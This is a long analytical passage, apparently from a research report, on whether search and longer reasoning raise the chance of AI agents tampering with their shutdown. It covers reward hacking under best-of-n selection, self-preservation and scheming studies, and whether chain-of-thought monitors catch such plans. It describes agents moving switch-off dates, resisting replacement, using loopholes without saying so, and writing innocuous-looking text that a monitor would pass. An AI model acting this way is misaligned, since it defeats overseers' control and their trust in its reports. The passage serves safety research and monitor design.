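Tree search can raise the odds much further than best-of-n for the same amount of sampling. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the program can sample 80 steps in total. It can sample eight complete plans and keep the best, which makes no plan more than eight times as likely. Or it can sample eight options for the first step, keep the best, and do the same for each later step.

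With the second method, each step can become up to eight times as likely as in the base model, given the steps before it. Over ten steps these factors multiply:

$$8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

The limit is now about a billion, the number of complete paths through a tree with eight branches at every step, even though the program samples only 80 of the tree's steps.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the actual increase will usually be smaller. Suppose each of the ten steps in the shutdown-avoiding plan has a 10% chance in the base model, given the steps before it. The whole plan then has a chance of one in ten billion, and best-of-eight raises that to at most eight in ten billion. If the program instead chooses among eight candidates at each step, and the scorer always ranks the avoiding step highest, each step has a 57% chance of selection. The whole plan then has a 0.36% chance, about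 36 million times the original.

A tree search reaches this worst case only if its scorer favours every step of the avoiding plan. A scorer that rates each step by its immediate usefulness is unlikely to rate "read the machine's lifecycle configuration" above "open the next dataset". It may well do so if it instead rates steps by how many analyses the finished plan will complete, provided it can predict where the configuration step leads. A search that passes later rewards back to earlier steps may well favour that step too. Tree search therefore gets closer to the worst case as the scorer gets better at predicting the later effects of each step.

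The plan may also have only a few unusual steps. If there are two, such as finding the configuration file and changing the date, and the scorer treats the other eight neutrally, the limit is $8^2$, or 64, which is far below a billion. If both unusual steps have a 1% chance, selecting step by step raises the chance of taking both from 0.01% to about 0.6%, while best-of-eight on whole plans raises it to at most 0.08%.

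Step-by-step selection can also work against shutdown avoidance. If the scorer always ranks "edit the shutdown script" last, a step with a 10% chance in the base model is chosen only when all eight options are that step, which happens once in 100 million. A reviewer can stop the plan by recognising just one indispensable step. This is a reason to check the steps that touch the shutdown controls, since the others may look harmless.

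The KL bound shows a similar gap. It is 1.20 for choosing among eight whole plans, but choosing among eight options at each of ten steps gives bounds that add up to 12.0. Best-of-n on whole plans would need about 460,000 samples to reach that total. Beirami and colleagues report a smaller advantage in practice, with block-by-block selection generally achieving a similar trade-off between reward and KL using a tenth as many samples.

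### When a better score means a worse plan

A scorer usually measures a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the number of analyses submitted. As the program draws more samples, it becomes more likely to find and select a plan that the proxy overrates.

Suppose 20% of ordinary plans complete eight analyses and nearly all the rest complete six. One plan in a thousand tampers with the shutdown and completes twelve. The scorer gives that plan 12 points, but the owner values it at zero.

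| Number of samples | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |

The average score the program measures rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only that number would think a thousand samples worked best.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Both the rise and the decline happened at a smaller divergence with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. The effect was about as large for larger language models as for smaller ones, so using a more capable model did not protect against a bad scorer.

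Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the scorer has often overrated the answer it scores highest. They prove that under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. This allows true quality to keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, although they call reward hacking "inevitable". Which of these happens depends on how the scorer's mistakes relate to its highest scores.

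A scorer can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be badly wrong about shutdown. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a scorer's error as the average squared difference from the true reward over the base model's outputs. In the example above, the scorer is perfect on 999 plans in a thousand and wrong by 12 points on the other. Its average squared error is 0.144, or a typical error of less than 0.4 points. Best-of-1,000 still has a 63% chance of selecting the plan that the scorer gets wrong.

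Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n degrades once $n$ passes a certain threshold. They also proved that no selection method can fully make up for a poor scorer. In the worst case, the result falls short of a good comparison policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error and $C$ measures how rarely the base model produces the outputs that the comparison policy favours. Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the selected outputs can drift from the base model's usual ones. It does this by accepting or rejecting samples at random according to their scores. Past a point set by the strength of that limit, drawing more samples doesn't make the results worse.

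Khalaf and colleagues propose softer selection. In soft best-of-n, the program picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. If one of twenty plans tampers and scores 12 while the others score 8, ordinary best-of-20 always picks it. Soft selection picks it 74% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 12.5% of the time with $\lambda = 0.25$. They also suggest drawing a random number of samples, a method they call Best-of-Poisson, and offer HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the setting at which true quality peaks. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that soft selection helps most when the scorer is poor.

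HedgeTune needs true ratings for a sample of outputs. If one plan in a thousand avoids shutdown, a calibration set of 1,000 plans will contain about one such plan, which is too few to set $\lambda$ reliably. An engineer who knows to look for and label such plans would do better to add a rule against tampering to the scorer or the reviewer.

Another remedy is to penalize unusual candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction fails, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the program subtracts points. On school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy was still 81.1% at 512. On harder reasoning problems from outside the network's training data, ordinary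 best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while accuracy with the penalty fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better still, at 22.1%.

This penalty would help prevent shutdown avoidance only if the plan looked unusual, but a plan to edit a configuration file may look much like the rest of a coding agent's work.

More training data can make a scorer safe to optimise further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

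$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the results closely. They conclude that $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, because a smaller budget wastes what the scorer has learned and a larger one risks over-optimising it. In their theoretical model, comparisons between some responses reveal nothing about the others. If that holds for shutdown, then a scorer trained on any number of comparisons that never involve tampering may still give tampering full marks.

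These experiments all measured correct answers or human preferences, not shutdown avoidance. They show that heavy selection exploits a scorer's errors, but whether any of those errors concerns shutdown depends on the scorer and the task.

### Where the bounds stop helping

The formulas assume independent samples from an unchanged model and prompt. A long chain of thought breaks this assumption, because each new idea depends on what the model has already written. An agent may be much more likely to consider a shortcut after the official route fails, as the benchmark traces suggest. Suppose the chance of proposing shutdown avoidance is 0.1% for each of the first three ideas and 10% for each of the next seven, after the agent hits an obstacle. The chance of discovery over all ten ideas is then 52%, while the formula with $p = 0.1\%$ gives 1%.

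Dependence between attempts can also make discovery less likely. If a model keeps rewording its first idea, ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

An average base rate can also be misleading. Suppose shutdown avoidance appears in 0.1% of samples overall, but only because 1% of tasks have a base rate of 10% and the rest have a base rate of zero. Drawing 100 samples per task finds it in almost every vulnerable task and in no others, or about 1% of all tasks, rather than the 9.5% calculated from the average. For the vulnerable tasks, 9.5% is far too low. Engineers therefore need base rates for individual tasks.

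The limit of $np$ rules out little when the base rate $p$ is high, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. For example, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of Palisade's first 100 runs, so no search could have made that behaviour more than about 1.27 times as likely.

The limit applies to a single run, and a popular agent may complete millions of runs. If the chance of a case is one in a million per run, there is a 63% chance of at least one case in a million runs. If best-of-10 makes a case ten times as likely in each run, the expected number rises from one to ten, and at least one is almost certain. The chance of discovering a rare plan depends on the total number of plans drawn, so a thousand runs with 100 samples each give it as many chances to appear as 100,000 runs with one sample each.

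### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Nobody can test an agent on millions of tasks before releasing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave on tens of thousands of prompts from tests on a few hundred. They estimated the probability $p_i$ that a single answer to prompt $i$ shows the behaviour. For $N$ prompts with one answer each, the chance of seeing it at least once is

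$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

This is the discovery formula with a separate base rate for each prompt, so it avoids the problem with averages. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test may miss them all. But the prompts it does include show how quickly the probabilities rise towards the top of the range.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

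$$\log\frac{1}{N} = a\,Q_\psi(N) + b$$

$Q_\psi(N)$ is the score that only one prompt in $N$ is expected to exceed. Extending the line to a larger $N$ forecasts the worst prompt's score in a larger deployment.

In one test of self-preservation, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts that assigned it a job and a personality, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would avoid taking it offline. One question might ask whether to implement changes that would temporarily shut it down. They used results from 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would produce. Across these questions and similar ones about seeking power and copying itself elsewhere, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14.

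The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful as a warning, though Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work. Each forecast also uses only ten test prompts, so an unlucky set can skew it.

An engineer could apply the method to external search by estimating base rates on a few hundred tasks, forecasting the worst rate among many thousands, and putting that rate into the formula for $n$ samples. If the forecast for the worst task were 5%, best-of-20 would find a shutdown-avoiding plan on that task 64% of the time. But the method assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. If a scaffold adds failed attempts and error messages to the prompt, the engineer would have to measure the base rates inside that scaffold, including after the official route has failed.

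## What happens when models reason longer or run in different scaffolds

The sampling formulas assume a fixed base rate, but the base rate may change when a model reasons for longer or runs in a different scaffold. A few experiments have varied how long models reason and recorded what they say about being switched off or replaced. Others have varied the scaffold but measured other behaviour. No published study appears to have varied the number of samples or the width of a tree search and counted how often the system avoided shutdown.

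### A question about being unplugged

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. Most of the main tasks are puzzles, such as counting two pieces of fruit in a question padded with irrelevant mathematics. The team also used 15 sets of safety questions that other researchers published in 2023. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being turned off. In a typical question, the developers tell the model that they have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, and the model answers whether it is okay with that.

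For Claude and the open-weight models, Gema and colleagues set the length of the reasoning in the prompt, which included a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, an instruction to use all of it, and a keyword that ranged from "think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran every question three times at each budget.

As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it was willing to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% in o3 and stayed at 71–72% in DeepSeek R1. Claude's 13-point fall over 953 questions is far too large to be sampling noise. The four-point rise in o3, which Gema and colleagues call weak, is much closer to what noise could produce.

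Sonnet 4's reasoning also changed in tone. Without reasoning, it tended to dismiss the question by writing that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, it acknowledged that it preferred to continue, but discussed this mostly in terms of usefulness. With 16,384, it wrote more emotionally about losing the chance to help people, and often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. Gema and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may reveal preferences that don't appear in short answers. It's also possible that a model told to write thousands of tokens about how it feels about being shut down will produce the kind of introspection that people write on that subject. The budget, the keyword and the length changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the prompt.

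These are stated preferences, not actions. The model had no tools and no way to prevent the shutdown. More importantly, it had no task that the shutdown would interrupt, so there was no useful plan for the model to find by reasoning longer. What the agent with twelve analyses to submit says about being switched off might not predict whether it moves the date.

Sonnet 4's result is also an exception. Gema and colleagues tested nine models and chose Survival Instinct for closer study because its trends were clear, while most trends on the other safety questions were flat or noisy. On questions about accepting changes to their objectives, several models gave less safe answers with reasoning switched on, but reasoning for longer made little further difference. Sonnet 4's fall from 60% to 47% does not by itself show that search produces a survival drive, since o3 moved the other way.

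### Answers that change from one sample to the next

A model that accepts being turned off 47% of the time on average might refuse on the same 53% of questions every time, or it might have a 47% chance of accepting on each question. Drawing ten samples per question changes nothing in the first case. In the second, the ten samples will include both answers 99.8% of the time, and the scorer then determines which answer is used.

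Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of instability. They split a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to give different answers. "Incoherence" here means variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent. The estimates of incoherence normally used at least 30 samples per question.

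Models were more incoherent on questions that led them to reason for longer. This held for science questions, coding tasks and the family of safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. For example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to one question about disconnection. That is closer to the second model than the first, at least for that question, so best-of-n sampling would have many different responses to choose from.

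Models also reason longer on harder questions, so some of this pattern reflects difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. On science and coding problems, the longer attempts were still less consistent, though similarly accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, made its errors somewhat more consistent, so a model that happens to reason longer on one attempt is evidently in a different state from one told to think hard.

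Combining several answers also reduced incoherence, so a scaffold that takes a vote among a model's samples would tend to make the model's behaviour around shutdown more predictable.

### A test in which more reasoning reduced self-preservation

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found that more reasoning made models less inclined to protect themselves. They asked models to decide on a software upgrade and checked whether a model answered differently as the current system than as the proposed replacement.

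Each of their 1,000 scenarios compares a system in use with a possible replacement that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average across a few standard benchmarks. The model decides twice, first as the system in use and then as the replacement, with the same numbers both times. It may reasonably think that a small gain isn't worth the trouble of switching, but it should think so in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it keeps itself when it is the system in use and also recommends itself when it is the replacement:

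$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{keep}_i \text{ when in use, and switch}_i \text{ when the replacement}\}$$

A perfectly consistent model scores 0%, and a model that flips a coin each time scores 25%. Migliarini and colleagues varied reasoning in three models or pairs of models.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% (low), 54.8% (medium) | 37.9% (high) |
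| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% (off) | 41.6% (on) |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% (Instruct version) | 33.2% (Thinking version) |

The results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B are more useful here because only the setting changed, while the weights stayed the same. The two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. The Thinking version went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the 43-point gap could come from its training, the text it writes before answering, or both. Its rate was also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 15 points over five runs.

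The InstrumentalEval benchmark has the same problem. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced it and examined whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than other models. That comparison is useful for studying training, but models trained this way usually also write longer chains of thought, and they have learned different habits. A higher rate among them therefore wouldn't show whether the search or the habits were responsible. To isolate search, an experimenter has to hold the weights fixed and change only how much the system searches.

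Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of reasoning. Of the 23 models Migliarini and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2-Chat had a rate of 61.3% with reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 13.8% without it.

They also had models judge the same scenarios as outsiders, with no role to defend. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B, when it was the system in use, disagreed with this neutral verdict more often than chance, while the Thinking version agreed with it more often than chance. This suggests that written reasoning helped the model compare the numbers instead of arguing for its side. Reasoning didn't always help, however. In one trace, a model noted that the new system was better on all four measures and then planned to bring up stability and integration costs, which were not in the prompt.

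Longer reasoning may also help a model guess what the testers want. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation", the Thinking version's rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the Instruct version's rose slightly. To check whether models were hiding a bias, they suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test. If models were hiding one, their rates should have risen. In one model the rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%, and in Qwen3-30B-Thinking it fell. This is some evidence against hiding, though the results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking are too noisy to be reliable.

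The two studies set models different problems, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the upgrade test, the numbers favour an answer, and a model that works through them carefully will usually be more consistent. The question "How do you feel about being unplugged?" has no numbers to work through. Neither study tests the case that the argument about search depends on, in which careful reasoning would show the model that avoiding shutdown gets more of its task done. On the machine with the deadline, better reasoning could help an agent notice that the switch-off date is in its way, but it could equally help the agent remember the written policy. Neither result shows which effect would be larger.

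### What changes when the scaffold changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on largely the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a multi-agent scaffold and a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a prompt into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers. The study scored 60,112 answers for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. None of the answers concerned shutdown or scheming.

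On average, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating them as equivalent to asking the model directly. The map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to have occurred because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the workers were answering a different question. Changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended could move scores by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold.

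The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with the map-reduce scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately. Gringras also cites a study that found a larger effect from scaffolding. In its 750 tasks for embodied agents, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

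For shutdown, the worrying part of this result is the text the scaffold leaves out. If a scaffold splits the data-analysis job among several workers and gives each its dataset and the deadline, but not the policy on the machine's lifecycle, a worker that postpones the switch-off date would be breaking a rule it had never seen. The base rate of shutdown avoidance would rise without any extra search, because the scaffold had dropped the policy.

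*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to shutdown. It tested five agents for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the agent's users don't share. Each of its 400 scenarios includes an ordinary task that the agent can finish honestly. The researchers varied four things: whether the agent has a long-term goal such as self-preservation, how much pressure it is under, how many hints it gets about pursuing the goal, and how much of its work someone monitors. The pressure might be a statement that the agent will be decommissioned and replaced if it fails to make progress.

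An explicit long-term goal raised scheming more than anything else. Separately, hints helped agents turn ideas in their reasoning into covert action. The Qwen models needed only light hints to scheme nearly all the time, whereas o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without acting on it. If the same happened with shutdown avoidance, counting only actions would miss agents that discovered it but didn't carry it out.

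These results are better evidence of what drives scheming than of how common it is, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, and they collected the scenarios with a long-term goal and a light hint already in place. They still found some scheming after removing all the added factors, but those scenarios had also passed this filter. In March 2026, Hopman and colleagues had already studied how prompts, tools and scaffold features affect scheming in realistic settings. Ruan and colleagues credit that study with separating an agent's willingness to scheme from its ability to do so, but note that it used only a handful of scenarios.

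An engineer writes the long-term goal in a prompt, and one part of a scaffold could easily pass a hint to another. For example, a planning module might tell the agent to "make sure the job can run to completion". Ruan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of search, so their study can't show whether a wide search would produce such hints on its own.

### The missing experiment

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, discusses two studies of self-preservation. One is Anthropic's experiment with the blackmailed executive, where only harmful action would preserve the model's goal. The review concludes that the evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenarios trigger. Neither Palisade nor Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared different amounts of search.

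A direct test would use one model and one task, such as the twelve analyses with time for only eight, in a sandbox with a dummy shutdown script. For best-of-n sampling it could run like this:

```
repeat for each run:
    plans = 100 plans from model.propose(task)
    for n in 1, 10, 100:
        for scorer in [counts analyses, counts analyses but rejects tampering]:
            pool = the first n plans
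            discovery = does any plan in pool tamper with the shutdown?
            best = the plan in pool that scorer rates highest
            selection = does best tamper with the shutdown?
            execution = does the agent tamper when told to carry out best?
```

If the discovery count rises with $n$ and the selection count doesn't, the scorer is rejecting the tampering plans that the search finds. If selection rises and execution doesn't, the model is refusing to carry out a plan that the program chose, which would be good to know before anyone relied on it. With the second scorer, selection should be close to zero at every $n$, and any tampering plan that is still selected will show what the rule fails to recognise.

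An experimenter who knows the base rate and the scores can calculate much of the best-of-n result. The experiment is more useful for tree search and longer reasoning, because they change which plans the model proposes. For these two methods, the experimenter would have to start each run from scratch and test two or three tree widths and several reasoning budgets. Tree search would also require a disposable copy of the machine for every branch.

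*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in reasoning models, found that the reasoning budget a user requests poorly predicts how much the model thinks, and recommends recording the actual amount. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but could fail on tasks that lower effort solved. When reasoning was off, agents compensated by taking more steps. An arm labelled "no reasoning" might therefore include a lot of search carried out through the scaffold loop, so the experimenter should log tokens, turns and tool calls in every arm.

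The experiment also needs a version in which tampering is useless, for instance because the machine shuts down only after the agent has had time to submit everything. If longer reasoning raises the base rate of tampering when tampering helps but doesn't change it when tampering is useless, that would be good evidence that the model works out the value of staying on as it reasons. A rise in both versions would look more like the effect Gema and colleagues found in Sonnet 4, where the model had nothing to gain. A fall in both would fit the view that reasoning mainly helps a model recall the rules.

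Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. To compare two arms with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435 runs per arm, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. By comparison, each variant in the benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 210 runs.

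The formula assumes that each arm has its own set of runs, but in the best-of-n procedure above, every value of $n$ uses the same plans, so a paired comparison would usually need fewer runs. The later stages are harder to measure because fewer runs reach them. If discovery happens in 10% of 435 runs, only about 43 remain for estimating how often the scorer selects the plan, and an estimate of 50% would be uncertain by about 15 points either way.

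Results on a single task are also weak evidence about other tasks. An experimenter could instead do 29 runs on each of 15 tasks, again 435 in total. But runs on the same task tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 435 runs estimate the average rate about as precisely as 114 independent runs would. Using the same 15 tasks in every arm and comparing the arms task by task would recover some of the lost precision.

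## Whether the written record reveals shutdown avoidance in time

If a wider search or longer reasoning leads an agent to a plan that avoids shutdown, someone may still catch the plan before the agent carries it out. For that to happen, the agent has to write the plan down, the system has to keep the record, a reader has to recognise that the plan avoids shutdown, and someone has to intervene in time. The reader is usually a monitor, another language model that checks the record and flags anything suspicious.

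The chance of stopping the plan is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{in time})$$

Each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. If all four are 90%, people stop the plan 66% of the time. If the first three are 90% but the chance that anyone opens the log before the agent acts is only 10%, the figure drops to 7%, and a better reader would barely raise it.

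| Form of search | Does the agent write the plan down? | Does the system keep it? | Can a reader recognise it? | Is there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n over written plans | Yes, in full | Only if the program saves the losers | Usually, because the whole plan is there | Yes, between choosing a plan and starting it |
| Tree search | Yes, one step at a time | Only if the program saves abandoned branches | Less easily, since a single step can look ordinary | Yes, if the branches are only text or run on a disposable copy |
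| Scaffold loop | The tool calls always, the reasons sometimes | Usually, in the log of calls | Easily, if a call changes a known shutdown file | Very little, unless the scaffold asks permission |
| Extended chain of thought | Often | Depends on the provider | Depends on how clearly the model writes | Until the next tool call, if a monitor can hold that call back |

Best-of-n over written plans does best at revealing shutdown avoidance in time. A careful engineer can fill most of the gaps in the other methods' records, but can't make a model's chain of thought include everything the model considers.

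### What the rejected candidates reveal

Suppose 1% of a model's plans for the data-analysis job avoid shutdown, and the program draws 100 plans each time it runs the job. At least one plan that avoids shutdown will then appear in 63% of runs. If the scorer always ranks such plans last and the agent never carries one out, an operator who saves only the winning plans will not see any of them.

After 100 jobs, the operator has 10,000 plans, of which about 100 avoid shutdown. That is enough to put the base rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. If an engineer replaced the scorer with one that counted only finished analyses, the chance of selecting a plan that avoids shutdown could jump from practically zero to 63%. The operator could predict this increase from the base rate before the change, because the record includes the losing plans.

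Internal search over the same hundred plans would leave a trace of only the one that the network acted on.

A chain of thought can also contain options the model rejected, as when GPT-5.5 wrote that moving the cloud credits needed approval and then didn't move them. But a monitor has to distinguish rejected ideas from adopted ones. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, described below, some runs by GPT-5.6 Sol looked suspicious to the monitor because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it.

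### Whether the reasoning text can be trusted

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. They often test this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when this pattern biased models towards wrong answers, they still wrote detailed arguments for those answers, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

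Newer reasoning models produce more faithful chains of thought, but still not faithful enough to rely on. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were, on average, substantially longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Faithfulness was also lower on harder questions.

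In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic's researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that gave a high score. The models learned to use the loophole but in most cases almost never wrote that they had. If shutdown avoidance is mainly a habit from training, the written record may not reveal it either, because a model that has learned to remove obstacles automatically may remove a shutdown script without writing why.

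There are two good replies. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain of thought false, since no short narrative could cover everything a network computes. A reader of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* replied that the tests used hints and loopholes so simple that a model could handle them in one forward pass. The reader was more hopeful about detecting long plans, such as working out how to behave in training to avoid modification, because the model would have to write them out.

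Researchers have tested the second reply by making the hints harder to use. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Emmons and colleagues separately found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. The same model can therefore leave out an easy hint and still write informative text about a difficult one.

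*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated this kind of test on newer models. It compared how often a model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint to how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, models gave the hinted answer about as rarely as they did without a hint.

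This may explain why Anthropic found that models' reasoning was less faithful on harder questions. If a hard question comes with an easy hint, the model needs little reasoning to use the hint, even if answering without it would take a lot.

### Reasoning a task requires and reasoning that accompanies an answer

A model may write its reasoning down because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to think aloud. This distinction is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AISI. The paper describes the readable reasoning of current models as a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

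Necessity gives the stronger protection because, as Roger argued, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. But Korbak and colleagues don't claim the text must include the incriminating steps. Even on a hard task, a model could leave those out and write down only the harmless ones.

When a model only tends to think aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps explain why. In faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer. If information can also flow directly from the prompt to the answer, the chain of thought may look convincing and agree with the answer without having produced it. The paper's requirements for faithful text closely resemble CeSIA's conditions for authentic reasoning.

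Suppose the agent with twelve analyses writes, "I'll check the machine's settings, then start on the next dataset," and changes the switch-off date while checking the settings. The text is true but omits the deadline, which made the change useful. A monitor that read only this text would probably pass it.

A plan this short needs little reasoning, so the argument from necessity is weak here. The evidence that agents tend to write such plans down is stronger. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark, agents linked 94% of the confirmed shortcuts to their tasks in writing. That rate is high given that they didn't need to write the link down, but most of those shortcuts didn't involve shutdown, and all the models that took them are older than GPT-6 Astra.

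The written record offers more protection as shutdown avoidance gets more elaborate. An agent would need many dependent steps to copy itself to another machine, keep the copy running and explain the extra cost. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues similarly that hidden influences can cause some harm by nudging a model's choices one at a time, but can't support complex scheming.

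### Measuring what a monitor can detect

A monitor needs only enough information to answer a particular question, such as whether the agent tampered with the shutdown, rather than a faithful account of everything the model computed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure directly how well a monitor can answer such questions. Each of the three kinds of evaluation has an obvious version for the simulated workplace.

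In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, they could run the same data-analysis job with and without a scheduled switch-off. In a process test, they use a task with only a few valid routes, such as a maths problem that needs one of two theorems, and ask the monitor which route the model took. An agent that finished all twelve analyses must have got an extension or changed the date, and the monitor would have to identify which. In an outcome test, they compare the monitor's prediction with something they can measure reliably, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding test.

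Guan, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper behind these results, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scored each combination of model and monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of clean cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a true negative rate of zero.

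Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may therefore give a model more chances to think of avoiding shutdown, but also give a monitor more chances to notice. But OpenAI couldn't say that every kind of behaviour was this visible, and monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy.

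The results also suggest that an operator could make search more readable by choosing a smaller model and having it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. The small model used more computation or gave up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each size only once, so the size of this tax is uncertain.

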